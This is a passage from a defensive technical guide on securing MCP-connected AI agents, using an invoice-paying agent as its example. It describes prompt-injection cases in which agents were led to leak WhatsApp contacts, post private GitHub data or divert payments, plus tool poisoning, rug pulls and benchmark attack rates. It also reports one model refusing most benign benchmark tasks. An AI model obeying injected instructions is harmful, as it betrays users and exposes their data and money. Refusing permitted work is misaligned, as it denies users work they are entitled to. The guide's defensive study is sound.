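A person had to approve the message, but the fault was hard to see. The approval window in Cursor, the application used in the demonstration, showed a phone number where the user might have expected a name, and the message appeared to be just "Hi" because the copied chats were further along the same line, out of view. Reading the tool's description in advance might not have helped either, because the server showed a harmless one until the user had approved the tool. The security blog Embrace The Red's *MCP* adds that a description can contain characters that the model reads but the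 screen does not display.

Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained the instructions. This also leaked the user's contacts, but it was harder, and the researchers had to adapt the text from the first experiment before it worked. They suggest that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train them, though two demonstrations are weak evidence for this. If they are right, an attacker who can write a tool description has more influence over an agent than one who can only send messages that it reads.

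The invoice agent's notes server is in the same position as the fact-of-the-day server. It has no access to the bank, but a sentence in the description of `file_note` could affect the account number the model writes in a call to `pay_invoice`. The inventory of the agent's tools included three sources of outside text and 72 routes by which that text could steer the agent. Adding the notes server's description as a fourth source brings the number of routes to 96.

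### Grants that cover a whole account

Willison's GitHub server example of the lethal trifecta came from another demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). An attacker posts an issue containing instructions to a user's public repository. When the user's agent reads the issue, it follows the instructions by fetching content from the user's private repositories and posting it publicly.

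The attack did not exploit a bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach the private repositories because it works with the user's own account. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) attributes the problem to the blanket access the user gives the server, which may let its tools read and write in every repository even if the user wanted help with only one.

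Here the agent uses its access to the user's entire GitHub account on behalf of a stranger who posted an issue. That access isn't limited to the repositories the task needs, and nothing checks whether the agent is about to post private content publicly. The leaked content appears in the public repository, where the owner and everyone else can see it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the researchers' view that developers can avoid such leaks by checking each action before they approve it, though the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

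A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, but it would not help a user whose task involves both repositories.

When one agent passes work to another, text the first agent read from a tool can reach the second as if it were a user's instruction. The NSA warns that the second agent may then act on that text, possibly with authority the first agent did not have.

### What correct code would fix

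A software engineer might object that these are ordinary faults with little connection to MCP. The compiler at Tymshare overwrote the billing file around 1977. Sign-in systems have also long had problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. One way to test the objection is to assume every honest server has perfect code and see which attacks still work.

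| Route | With perfectly coded honest servers |
|---|---|
| Consent flaw | Stops. The proxy asks the user about each new client. |
| Token passthrough | Stops. The server rejects tokens issued for other services. |
| Caller identity confusion | Stops, provided that callers identify themselves. |
| Instructions in another server's tool description | Continues. The honest server receives a valid call from an authorized agent. |
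| Blanket grant | Mostly continues. A server can offer narrower permissions, but the user may grant broad ones or need them. |
| Delegation between agents | Continues. The mistake happens when the second agent reads the text. |

The objection is right about the first three rows, although MCP makes these faults more likely. Many operators allow automatic registration, which the consent flaw depends on, because they want their servers to work with clients they have never heard of. For caller identity confusion, Huang and colleagues blame server developers, not the specification. The NSA, writing before the July 2026 revision, puts more of the blame on the protocol because the protocol lets developers decide whether to link a session to an identity at all. These views are compatible because the current guidance requires servers that implement authorization to verify every request, but implementing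 authorization is still optional.

Even bug-free code fails in the cases in the other rows because a server can identify which program sent a call but not who wrote the text that led to it. If a supplier's email causes the invoice agent to write the wrong account number, the bank's server still receives the call from the right agent with the right token.

This weakness also exists outside MCP. Embrace The Red got the same result from a ChatGPT integration built on OpenAPI, an older format for describing APIs, by putting a message in the interface description. Any agent that reads tool descriptions as text has the problem. MCP adds a way for a host to collect descriptions from servers while it is running, so an agent can easily end up with descriptions from several unrelated operators.

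In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much MCP adds to the success rate of attacks on agents. They adapted existing tests of agent security, added some of their own, and compared agents that used tools through MCP with agents that called equivalent tools directly. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the rates were 61.3% and 19.7%. With one hostile server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

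These rates are a poor guide to current agents, because the experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and the first version of the specification. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the tools and the injected text were the same in both conditions, and Maloyan and Namiot do not really explain why instructions in a document worked more often when the document arrived through MCP (47.8% against 31.2%). The effect of adding servers is easier to believe, since each one adds tools that an attacker can use through injected text.

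In the same experiments, blocking all data flow between servers reduced cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. The invoice agent has to carry details from the mail to the accounts and the bank, so the company can't completely separate those connections. It can ask the notes server's operator for a code audit, which could establish whether another customer can write to the company's notes. But the audit would not prevent the operator, or someone who broke into the server, from later changing a tool description and diverting a payment.

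## Choosing MCP servers and noticing when they change

The supplier of an MCP server, like the supplier of an accounting package, can often change the software after a company has started using it. But an MCP server also puts text into the agent's context and receives whatever the model writes in a call, so the firm that supplies the invoice agent's notes server can read the company's notes and influence its payments.

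### What a local server can reach

A local server normally runs with the same privileges as the host that starts it. Its tool list describes what the model can request but does not limit what the program can do. If the company installed the notes server on an accountant's laptop, the agent would see only `file_note`, but the program could open any file the accountant can open, including one that holds the bank token.

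The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes three ways to attack a machine through a local server. An attacker can put a harmful startup command in the host's configuration, hide harmful code in the server itself, or use a web page to reach an insecure server left running. The guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can use.

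Software that connects hosts to servers can have the same weakness. For hosts that support only local servers, mcp-remote runs on the user's machine and relays calls to a remote server. During sign-in, the remote server sends mcp-remote a web address to open for authorization, and mcp-remote did not check that address properly. According to JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), a malicious server could supply an address that made the user's machine run a command. Users may have thought that a remote server could not affect their own machines. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The package had been downloaded more than 437,000 times when BeyondMachines published *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise*.

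CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test MCP servers. The tool has a browser page and a proxy that can start local servers. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate requests, so a malicious website could use the developer's browser to make the proxy run commands. Requiring a token blocks that attack, but according to the protocol's guidance, an attacker who gets a script to run inside the client's own page can steal the token and send the same requests.

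### The dispute over startup commands

To start a local server, the host reads a command from its configuration and runs it. Cantina traces the command through the official Python SDK, where it passes directly from the settings to the function that starts a process. In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this design is itself a critical vulnerability.

OX Security's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the startup command for their own server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* recounts that the application ran any command, even when no MCP server started and the user saw an error. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company ran commands on six live production platforms and that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test server. The 200,000 in the title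 is an estimate of exposed installations, and OX sells a product that detects this kind of exposure.

According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical post by the developer of a rival security tool, Anthropic replied that the behaviour is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. Stdio is the direct channel between a host and a local server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position, on the grounds that a malicious local server can already execute any code because the user has run it, and that the channel "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves.

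This argument holds on a laptop where only the owner can edit the configuration, since the owner can run any command anyway. It is weaker when other people can edit the configuration. OX found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and could take over servers without logging in. In the coding application Windsurf, prompt injection could run a command without the user clicking anything.

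OX also tested Flowise, whose developers permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. The researchers got past this filter with an option of a permitted command. This is evidence against leaving the problem to each application's developers, but also against one of OX's proposals, a default list of allowed commands. OX's advice to let users choose only among complete, preconfigured commands looks sounder, because it leaves no arguments for an attacker to alter.

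Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed that clients obtain a user's approval before they run an installation command, and the protocol's maintainers have since adopted the proposal. A client that offers one-click installation must now show the exact command in full, which helps only users who can recognize a dangerous one. Installation services can also check servers themselves. GitHub's service was an exception in OX's tests, and SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* presents this as proof that such checks are possible.

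The company can protect its own agent without waiting for the dispute to end. Only an administrator should be able to edit the host's configuration file, and none of the agent's tools should be able to write to it.

### Why published fault rates range from 1% to 92%

Several researchers have tried to measure how many MCP servers are insecure. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers on the internet. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet search engines, and confirmed 640 servers by sending each address the protocol's opening message. Padilla then ran 34 tests on 414 of them, some by checking metadata and some by sending requests, and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers after checking them by hand. One let an attacker alter a database query, and another could make a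 server send requests inside its operator's cloud network.

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, obtained source code for 14,353 and searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Kraishan also cites two earlier studies, in which Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers, and Li and Gao examined 67,057 entries in six registries, focusing on metadata and on attacks that use misleading names.

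| Study | What it examined | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 67,057 registry entries | Vulnerable servers found through the entries | 833 servers, or 1.2% of entries |
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 open-source servers | General software vulnerabilities | 7.2% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | Any high-severity pattern | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |
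| Padilla | 414 live servers | No OAuth | 91.8% |

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that control access with an API key instead of OAuth. In the third scan, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credentials. Padilla also left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so the tested group probably leans towards open ones. Neither the 91.8% nor the 23% is a rate for all MCP servers. Huang and colleagues' 46.4% measures insecure authorization in code.

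The 1.2% figure also depends on which entries are counted. The same server can appear in several registries, and Kraishan cites a study of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of low value. If many of Li and Gao's 67,057 entries are duplicates or dead projects, the share of working servers with a vulnerability is higher.

Automated scanners also raise false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that 56% were real. For command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command, only 7 of 42 findings were real. The scanner had flagged 1.06% of servers for this flaw, and multiplying by 7/42 gives a corrected rate of 0.18%. For token passthrough, 33 of 42 findings were real, and correcting the rate the same way lowers it only from 0.68% to 0.54%. These rates are hard to compare with those from studies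 that did not similarly measure their scanners' accuracy.

The two 2026 studies differ most on tool poisoning. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for it, while Kraishan's scanner flagged none of 14,353. Padilla searched live tool descriptions for 47 known forms of injected instruction, tried to plant false tools, and warns that the counts for each category are estimates. Kraishan's patterns reduced false alarms by ignoring wording that warns the model against attacks, but they could not recognize disguised instructions. The evidence suggests that openly written instructions like those in demonstrations are rare in registered servers, but it provides little information about better-hidden ones.

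Scanning a server's code and testing the live server also reveal different faults. A code scan cannot detect that an operator has switched authentication off, and a test over the internet cannot reach a local server.

### When an approved server changes

When a user approves a server, they approve its tools as they are at that time. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes a rug pull as a later change to a server's tools or descriptions that introduces malicious behaviour. Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server did this by replacing a harmless tool description with a malicious one after the user had approved the tool.

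The notes server could change in two ways. Its operator, or an intruder, could rewrite the description of `file_note` to divert a payment. Or the description could stay the same while the program behind it started copying every note to another address. Comparing the old and new descriptions would reveal only the first change.

Kraishan examined 8,900 registered servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the text or destination changed. About nine in ten of these servers had edited their general description, and since any edit counts, many of these changes were probably harmless. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine,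 but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry does not record tool definitions, so these figures do not cover the text that matters most to an agent. A server can rewrite the description of `file_note` without leaving any trace in the registry. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, though this may only mean that careless development produces both.

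At least half of the servers that changed at all first changed within a day of their first version. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed were live on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary test copies, and some may have come back, but a company should check that a server is maintained before an agent depends on it.

### Vetting a server and pinning it

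The company should vet a server before connecting it, then pin it, which means fixing the exact version and tool definitions it has approved.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: identify the publisher and follow the publisher's own link | Imitations under a similar name | A careless publisher, or one whose account an attacker controls |
| Maintenance: look for recent fixes and a contact for security reports | Abandoned projects | Undiscovered flaws in active projects |
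| Code review | Missing authorization checks, tokens passed on, unexplained network connections | Later versions, and whatever a remote operator runs in place of the published code |
| Pinned version and package hash | Updates that nobody approved | Flaws already in that version, and changes in unpinned dependencies |
| Hashes of tool descriptions | Any change to a tool's name, description or schema | New behaviour behind the same description, and instructions in tool results |
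| Isolation | A local server opening files or network addresses it does not need | Text that reaches the model, and misuse of data the agent sends |
| Renewed approval after a change | Changes that a reader can recognize as dangerous | Changes that a reader accepts without understanding them |

A listing in a registry is weak evidence of provenance. Anyone can publish in the main public registry, and most of the registries OX tried accepted its malicious server. Popularity helps only a little. Kraishan estimates that the odds of a high-severity finding are about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 GitHub stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and larger servers had more findings. Recent maintenance did not predict fewer findings, but it is still worth checking because someone will have to fix any flaws found later.

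Kraishan's accuracy figures also help with code review. For unpinned dependencies, 93% of the checked findings were real, so a company can let a scanner block servers that have them. Warnings about command injection are usually false, so a developer should trace whether outside input reaches a command before rejecting the server.

Pinning blocks fixes as well as harmful updates. A company that had pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 would have kept a critical flaw until someone approved the next version, so someone has to follow security announcements for every pinned server. For a remote server, the company can also pin the host name, as Kraishan recommends, so that a move to a new host triggers a new review.

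A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if even one character does. This Python function makes one for a tool:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Here `tool` is the whole entry from the server's list, including the name, description and schema. Sorting the fields prevents a false alarm when the server returns them in a different order. The company stores the hash when it approves the tool. The host recalculates it each time it fetches the list and withholds the tool from the model if the two hashes differ. A hash of only part of the entry can miss changes to the rest. Padilla's test for rug pulls compared tool names and a hash of the schema, so it could miss a rewritten description. It also waited only 30 seconds or one tool call between checks, too short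 to catch a server that changes a month later.

When a hash differs, the reviewer should see the old and new entries side by side, with invisible characters displayed. If most changes are small edits, reviewers may start approving them without reading them. The company can reduce that risk by keeping the old version in use and reviewing updates in batches at set times, with urgent security fixes handled separately.

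The notes server is remote, so the company cannot pin its code or sandbox it. It can pin the host name, hash the tool entry, and have the host show the model a stored copy of the approved description, so that a rewritten description does not reach the model. The model would still receive the server's replies, and the operator would still receive every note. If the operator will supply the source code, the company could run a reviewed copy on its own machines. It could also write its own connector to the notes database, which may be less work than monitoring someone else's server when the only tool takes an invoice number and a text.

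## Issuing credentials and deciding which actions need approval

A company that writes its own connector to the notes database relies on one fewer outside operator, but its invoice agent still needs credentials for the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. The company has to decide whose identity those credentials carry, what they permit, and which calls need a further check even when the credentials are valid.

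### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest option is to let the agent sign in as an employee, but it can then do everything that employee can do. For an accountant, that may include creating suppliers and approving payments of $50,000. The bank's log would show the accountant's name beside payments the accountant never saw. Using each employee's own identity makes more sense for an assistant that serves many people, because the services it calls apply each person's permissions, so one employee can't use the agent to read another's files.

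A shared service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs sign in with it. The account keeps working when an employee leaves, but the company can't tell from the log which program acted, and it can't cancel one program's access without cutting off the rest.

The third option is to give the agent its own identity. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. They want each agent to have its own keys or certificates, and they want companies to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any others. If the invoice agent has its own identity, the company can give it less access than any accountant has, find its actions in the logs and cancel its access without cancelling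 anyone else's.

An agent that works for several people needs a credential that names both the agent and the person it is acting for. Otherwise, every user gets the agent's permissions. The invoice agent works for the accounts department as a whole, so its credential only needs to name the agent.

MCP does not supply such an identity. Since July 2026, clients should state their name with each request, but a program can give any name. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's analysis of the release candidate, lists agent identity, delegation and audit among the matters the specification still does not cover.

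A separate identity also gives little protection if its permissions are too broad. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

### Tokens that fit one job

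When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it intends to use. Model Context Protocol notes that this sets the token's audience only if the authorization server, which issues the token, supports the feature.

Model Context Protocol recommends that a server reply to an unauthorized request by naming the scopes the request needs. The client should then ask for only those. If the server names none, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's maintainers intend that list to be minimal, but each server's operator writes its own, so the company should read it before connecting.

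A client whose token lacks a scope it needs can request a broader token, a procedure called step-up authorization. Suppose the invoice agent has a token for reading orders and tries to change a supplier's record. The server refuses and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so a long run can end with a token that permits everything the agent needed during the run. A client acting on its own behalf may abort instead, and an unattended invoice agent should do so. Many models already try a more powerful tool after an error, and automatic step-up would give them a more powerful token as well.

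Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. In May 2026 the NSA criticised MCP for leaving the renewal and cancellation of tokens to developers. MCP's July revision still recommends short lifetimes without setting a maximum. For high-impact actions, the joint guidance recommends just-in-time credentials, which the company issues when the agent needs them. The agent itself can still misuse a token while it is valid.

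A server that has to call another service can use token exchange, a standard alternative to passing on the client's token. The server sends the token it received to an authorization server, which returns a different token issued for the second service and, if the company chooses, with fewer permissions.

Employees also have to consent to each client that connects through a proxy, which in a large company means many separate decisions. Enterprise-managed authorization moves these decisions to the company's sign-in system, where an administrator decides who may connect to which servers. Descope, which sells sign-in software, describes it as part of the July revision, while Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration* dates its release to just before that revision. The extension is optional, so the company has to check that both its host and its servers support it.

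### What the July 2026 revision tightened

A client that connects to several MCP servers may deal with several authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server tricks the client into sending it an authorization code that a legitimate one issued. Under the revision, before the user signs in, the client records which authorization server it has chosen. If the response names its issuer, the client must compare that name with its record and stop if they differ. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) only recommends that authorization servers include the name, so the check does not always happen. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

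Clients must also store their own credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and may not use them with any other. An attacker who redirects the client to a false authorization server therefore doesn't receive those credentials. The company's client also has to register again if the notes server's operator moves to a new authorization server.

The revision deprecates the automatic registration that the proxy consent attack depends on. The replacement identifies a client by the web address of a document that describes the client. Automatic registration will remain available for at least twelve months for authorization servers that don't support the new method.

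Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a review for the Agentic AI Foundation, that these ideas are established OAuth practice, which the revision makes explicit for MCP. They help a client and a server establish who issued a credential and for whom. Authorization is still optional, and a valid token doesn't show that anyone intended a particular action, such as a payment to a fraudster's account.

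### How often injected instructions still work

The company could worry less about valid tokens if models reliably ignored instructions in the material they read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The researchers split each task between several agents and planted instructions in the data the agents read. Each model had one attempt at each of 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

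| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

The two strongest models did far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a model can have a low rate without having good judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed most ordinary tasks and probably failed many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

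An attacker can write to the invoice agent more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rate for GPT-5.5 was zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.4%, a rate that would give the same attacker a 33% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures could be too high if the model resists every version of an attack, or too low because a real attacker can revise an email that fails, while the benchmark's attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as general immunity, and cite a large trial in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

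A better model is therefore worth paying for, but it can't be the only thing between a stranger's email and the bank account.

### Rules that check each call

A rule enforced by ordinary software applies no matter what the model has read. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to place defences in MCP systems, describes the host as the final programmable control point before a tool runs. It finds that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave gaps in the host. Anyone who obtains the bank token can bypass a rule in the host, so the company should keep that token in a small payment program and let the agent send requests only to that program.

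The best protection for the account number is to stop asking the model for it. The agent supplies the invoice number, the order number and the amount, and the payment program takes the account from the supplier's record. It then applies a check like this one:

```python
def check_payment(invoice, amount, order, paid, spent_today):
    if amount <= 0 or (order.supplier, invoice) in paid:
        return "deny"
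    if amount > order.unpaid or amount > LIMIT:
        return "ask"
    if spent_today + amount > DAILY_LIMIT:
        return "ask"
    return "allow"
```

The second line rejects an invoice that the company has already paid. That stops an agent from splitting a $6,000 invoice into two payments of $3,000. It also stops a client from paying twice if it resends a request after losing its connection. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The daily limit restricts the total damage from many small payments that each look reasonable.

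Researchers have built more general versions, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences, includes several. It describes ROPE, which tracks where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. Progent uses a second language model to write rules for the user's task, and ordinary code then enforces them. Generated rules suit an agent whose tasks vary, but the second model may get them wrong. The invoice agent does the same job every day, so a person can write its rules once and check them.

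### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A rule on each call leaves the model free to choose among permitted calls after reading a stranger's text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes that choice away. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, the use of two models with different privileges. Going by the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a CaMeL version of the invoice agent would work like this:

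1. A planning model reads the company's instruction, but no mail. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, extracts the invoice details, looks up the order and pays if they match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the extraction it gives the email to a second model that has no tools and can only return values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
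4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. One policy might be that an account number from an email can never reach `pay_invoice`.

A request in the email for a copy of a contract can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The email can still supply a false amount, or make a false invoice look like a match so that the program takes the branch that pays. Catching such cases depends heavily on how good the policies in step 4 are. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its normal data tracking, and none succeeded in strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences the program's branches. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark.

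CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The first agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Across the five models in the benchmark, protecting each agent separately reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. A version that sends instructions and data through separate channels reduced it to zero.

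Separate CaMeL protection makes agents less flexible. On a second benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program without information about what the data would look like.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favourable results for versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to agents that run shell commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and the Progent version cut the number of useful results by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The CaMeL version kept only a check on commands, without the interpreter and the second model, so its result is weak evidence against the full design, but it does show that a company can't expect a partial copy to give the protection reported for the full design.

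The invoice agent would lose little from a fixed plan, because every invoice goes through the same steps. The company could even write the program itself and use a model only to read invoices. In the joint guidance, the agencies also advise considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks.

### Asking a person

Some decisions, such as whether to accept a supplier's price increase, can't be reduced to a rule. The usual solution is to ask a person, but most of the open-source host applications that Majeed and colleagues surveyed don't require human approval. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0%, was a log and a list of permitted tools but no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step. The survey examined source code, so it doesn't show how often users switch approval off in the applications that have it.

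An approval step also doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the request. In May 2026, Li, Khabra and colleagues asked 16 people who had used AI agents how they handled such requests (*Options, Not Clicks*). Only 3 said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. This is weak evidence for approval fatigue, because the group was small, the researchers recruited it through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the habits were self-reported. In the experiment that followed, the same people chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of their decisions with an ordinary approval window.

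The same paper proposes ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its MCP servers and limits how far each approval extends. An ordinary "Always Allow" covers every call to a tool, whatever the arguments, so a user who approves a search of one folder also approves searches of the whole disk. ConLeash describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. It allows calls that fall within an earlier approval and asks the user about calls that go beyond it, offering choices such as "this file" or "this folder". Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

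Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 artificial sequences of calls, where it made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. They derived the right answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the score mostly measures how accurately ConLeash classifies calls. Only two of the sequences involved finance, and neither contained a violation.

In the second test, which used 50 real work sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues identified 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). A standing "Always Allow" caught none, and the automatic mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a model judges each call, caught 6. The automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it was not designed to catch a harmless-looking deletion in the wrong project. The comparison still shows that a model's judgement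 of risk cannot replace a record of what the user agreed to.

With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, each with a boundary. That saved them some later requests, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. ConLeash uses a language model to classify calls, which took 4.69 seconds per call, though that delay would hardly matter for invoices. It does not defend against malicious servers. Permissions with boundaries are easy to adopt without ConLeash. For example, "Always allow payments to this supplier, up to $2,000, against an open order" is safer than "always allow `pay_invoice`".

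### What the agencies recommend

The joint guidance of April 2026 sets a stricter standard for approval than most applications meet. Under it, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They should sort actions by impact, likelihood of harm and reversibility, and require approval before any high-impact action. The agencies also want systems to check permission at every request. In one of their scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who later takes over one component can use the result of that check to reach customers' accounts.

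They advise organisations to give agents little access at first, extend it as experience accumulates, and use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Unattended payments of $5,000 are hard to reconcile with that advice. A company that wants to allow them anyway should at least make them easy to check and hard to misdirect.

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is about MCP itself. Besides checking arguments, it recommends:

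- blocking an argument from passing between components when its source is unclear
- sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only known addresses
- signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them
- searching the company's own network for MCP servers that nobody approved.

The NSA wrote this for the previous version of the protocol. Its warnings about hijacked sessions matter less for servers that use the stateless July revision, but the rest still applies.

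Neither document includes measurements of how well its recommendations work, but some deserve more confidence than others. A rule in ordinary code does the same thing every time. The joint guidance also suggests having a second agent approve moderately important actions, which is less reliable if both agents use the same model and read the same email.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

These choices leave the agent with seven of the thirteen tools in the inventory. The agent has its own identity and a separate token for each service.

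| Tools | Credential | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_supplier_mail`, `open_attachment` | Read-only token for the invoice mailbox | Allow |
| `get_order`, `get_supplier`, `get_payment_history` | Read-only accounting token | Allow |
| `pay_invoice`, within the limits and matching an order | Token for the payment program, which alone holds the bank token | Allow |
| `pay_invoice`, above a limit or the order's unpaid amount | Same | Ask a person |
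| `pay_invoice`, for an invoice already paid | Same | Deny |
| `file_note` | Token for the notes server only | Allow, with software composing the text from the invoice number, order number and amount |
| `update_supplier`, `send_mail` | None | Remove. Staff confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file |
| `search_internal_mail`, `get_contract`, `get_balance`, `read_portal_message` | None | Remove, because matching an invoice to an order does not require them |

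The payment limit is a choice between exposure and work. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a month, of which 240 are for up to $1,000, 120 are for more than that but no more than $5,000, and 40 are larger. If each approval takes three minutes, and few invoices need approval for other reasons, the limits compare as follows:

| Largest payment without approval | Approvals a month | Staff time a month |
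|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 hours |
| $1,000 | 160 | 8 hours |
| $5,000 | 40 | 2 hours |

If someone reviews the waiting payments twice a day, approval delays a payment by about half a working day at most. That rarely matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it can when a supplier offers a discount for prompt payment or won't ship until it's paid. The company can move those invoices to the front of the queue.

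A limit of $1,000 is a sensible start. The six extra hours a month give the company a record of how often its staff correct the agent, and it can raise the limit to $5,000 if corrections are rare. If all 400 payments needed approval, a reviewer who saw twenty correct ones a day might stop checking them. The approval screen should show the supplier, the amount, the order and any recent change of bank details. The payment program should take all of these from the company's own records, because a summary written by the model could repeat false details from the fraudster's email.

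## Finding why the same request leads to different actions

On Monday the invoice agent matches invoice 2217 to its order and pays it. On Tuesday, in a trial with a copy of the same invoice, it looks up the supplier's payment history first. Engineers call this non-determinism, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs or actions. The cause may be how software picks the model's next word, the arithmetic behind the model's scores, or a change outside the model between the two days. The company has to find out which, because changing the model's settings won't help if the cause is that someone edited the purchase order on Monday night.

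### Sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how software turns these scores into a choice. A formula called softmax first converts them into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T))
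```

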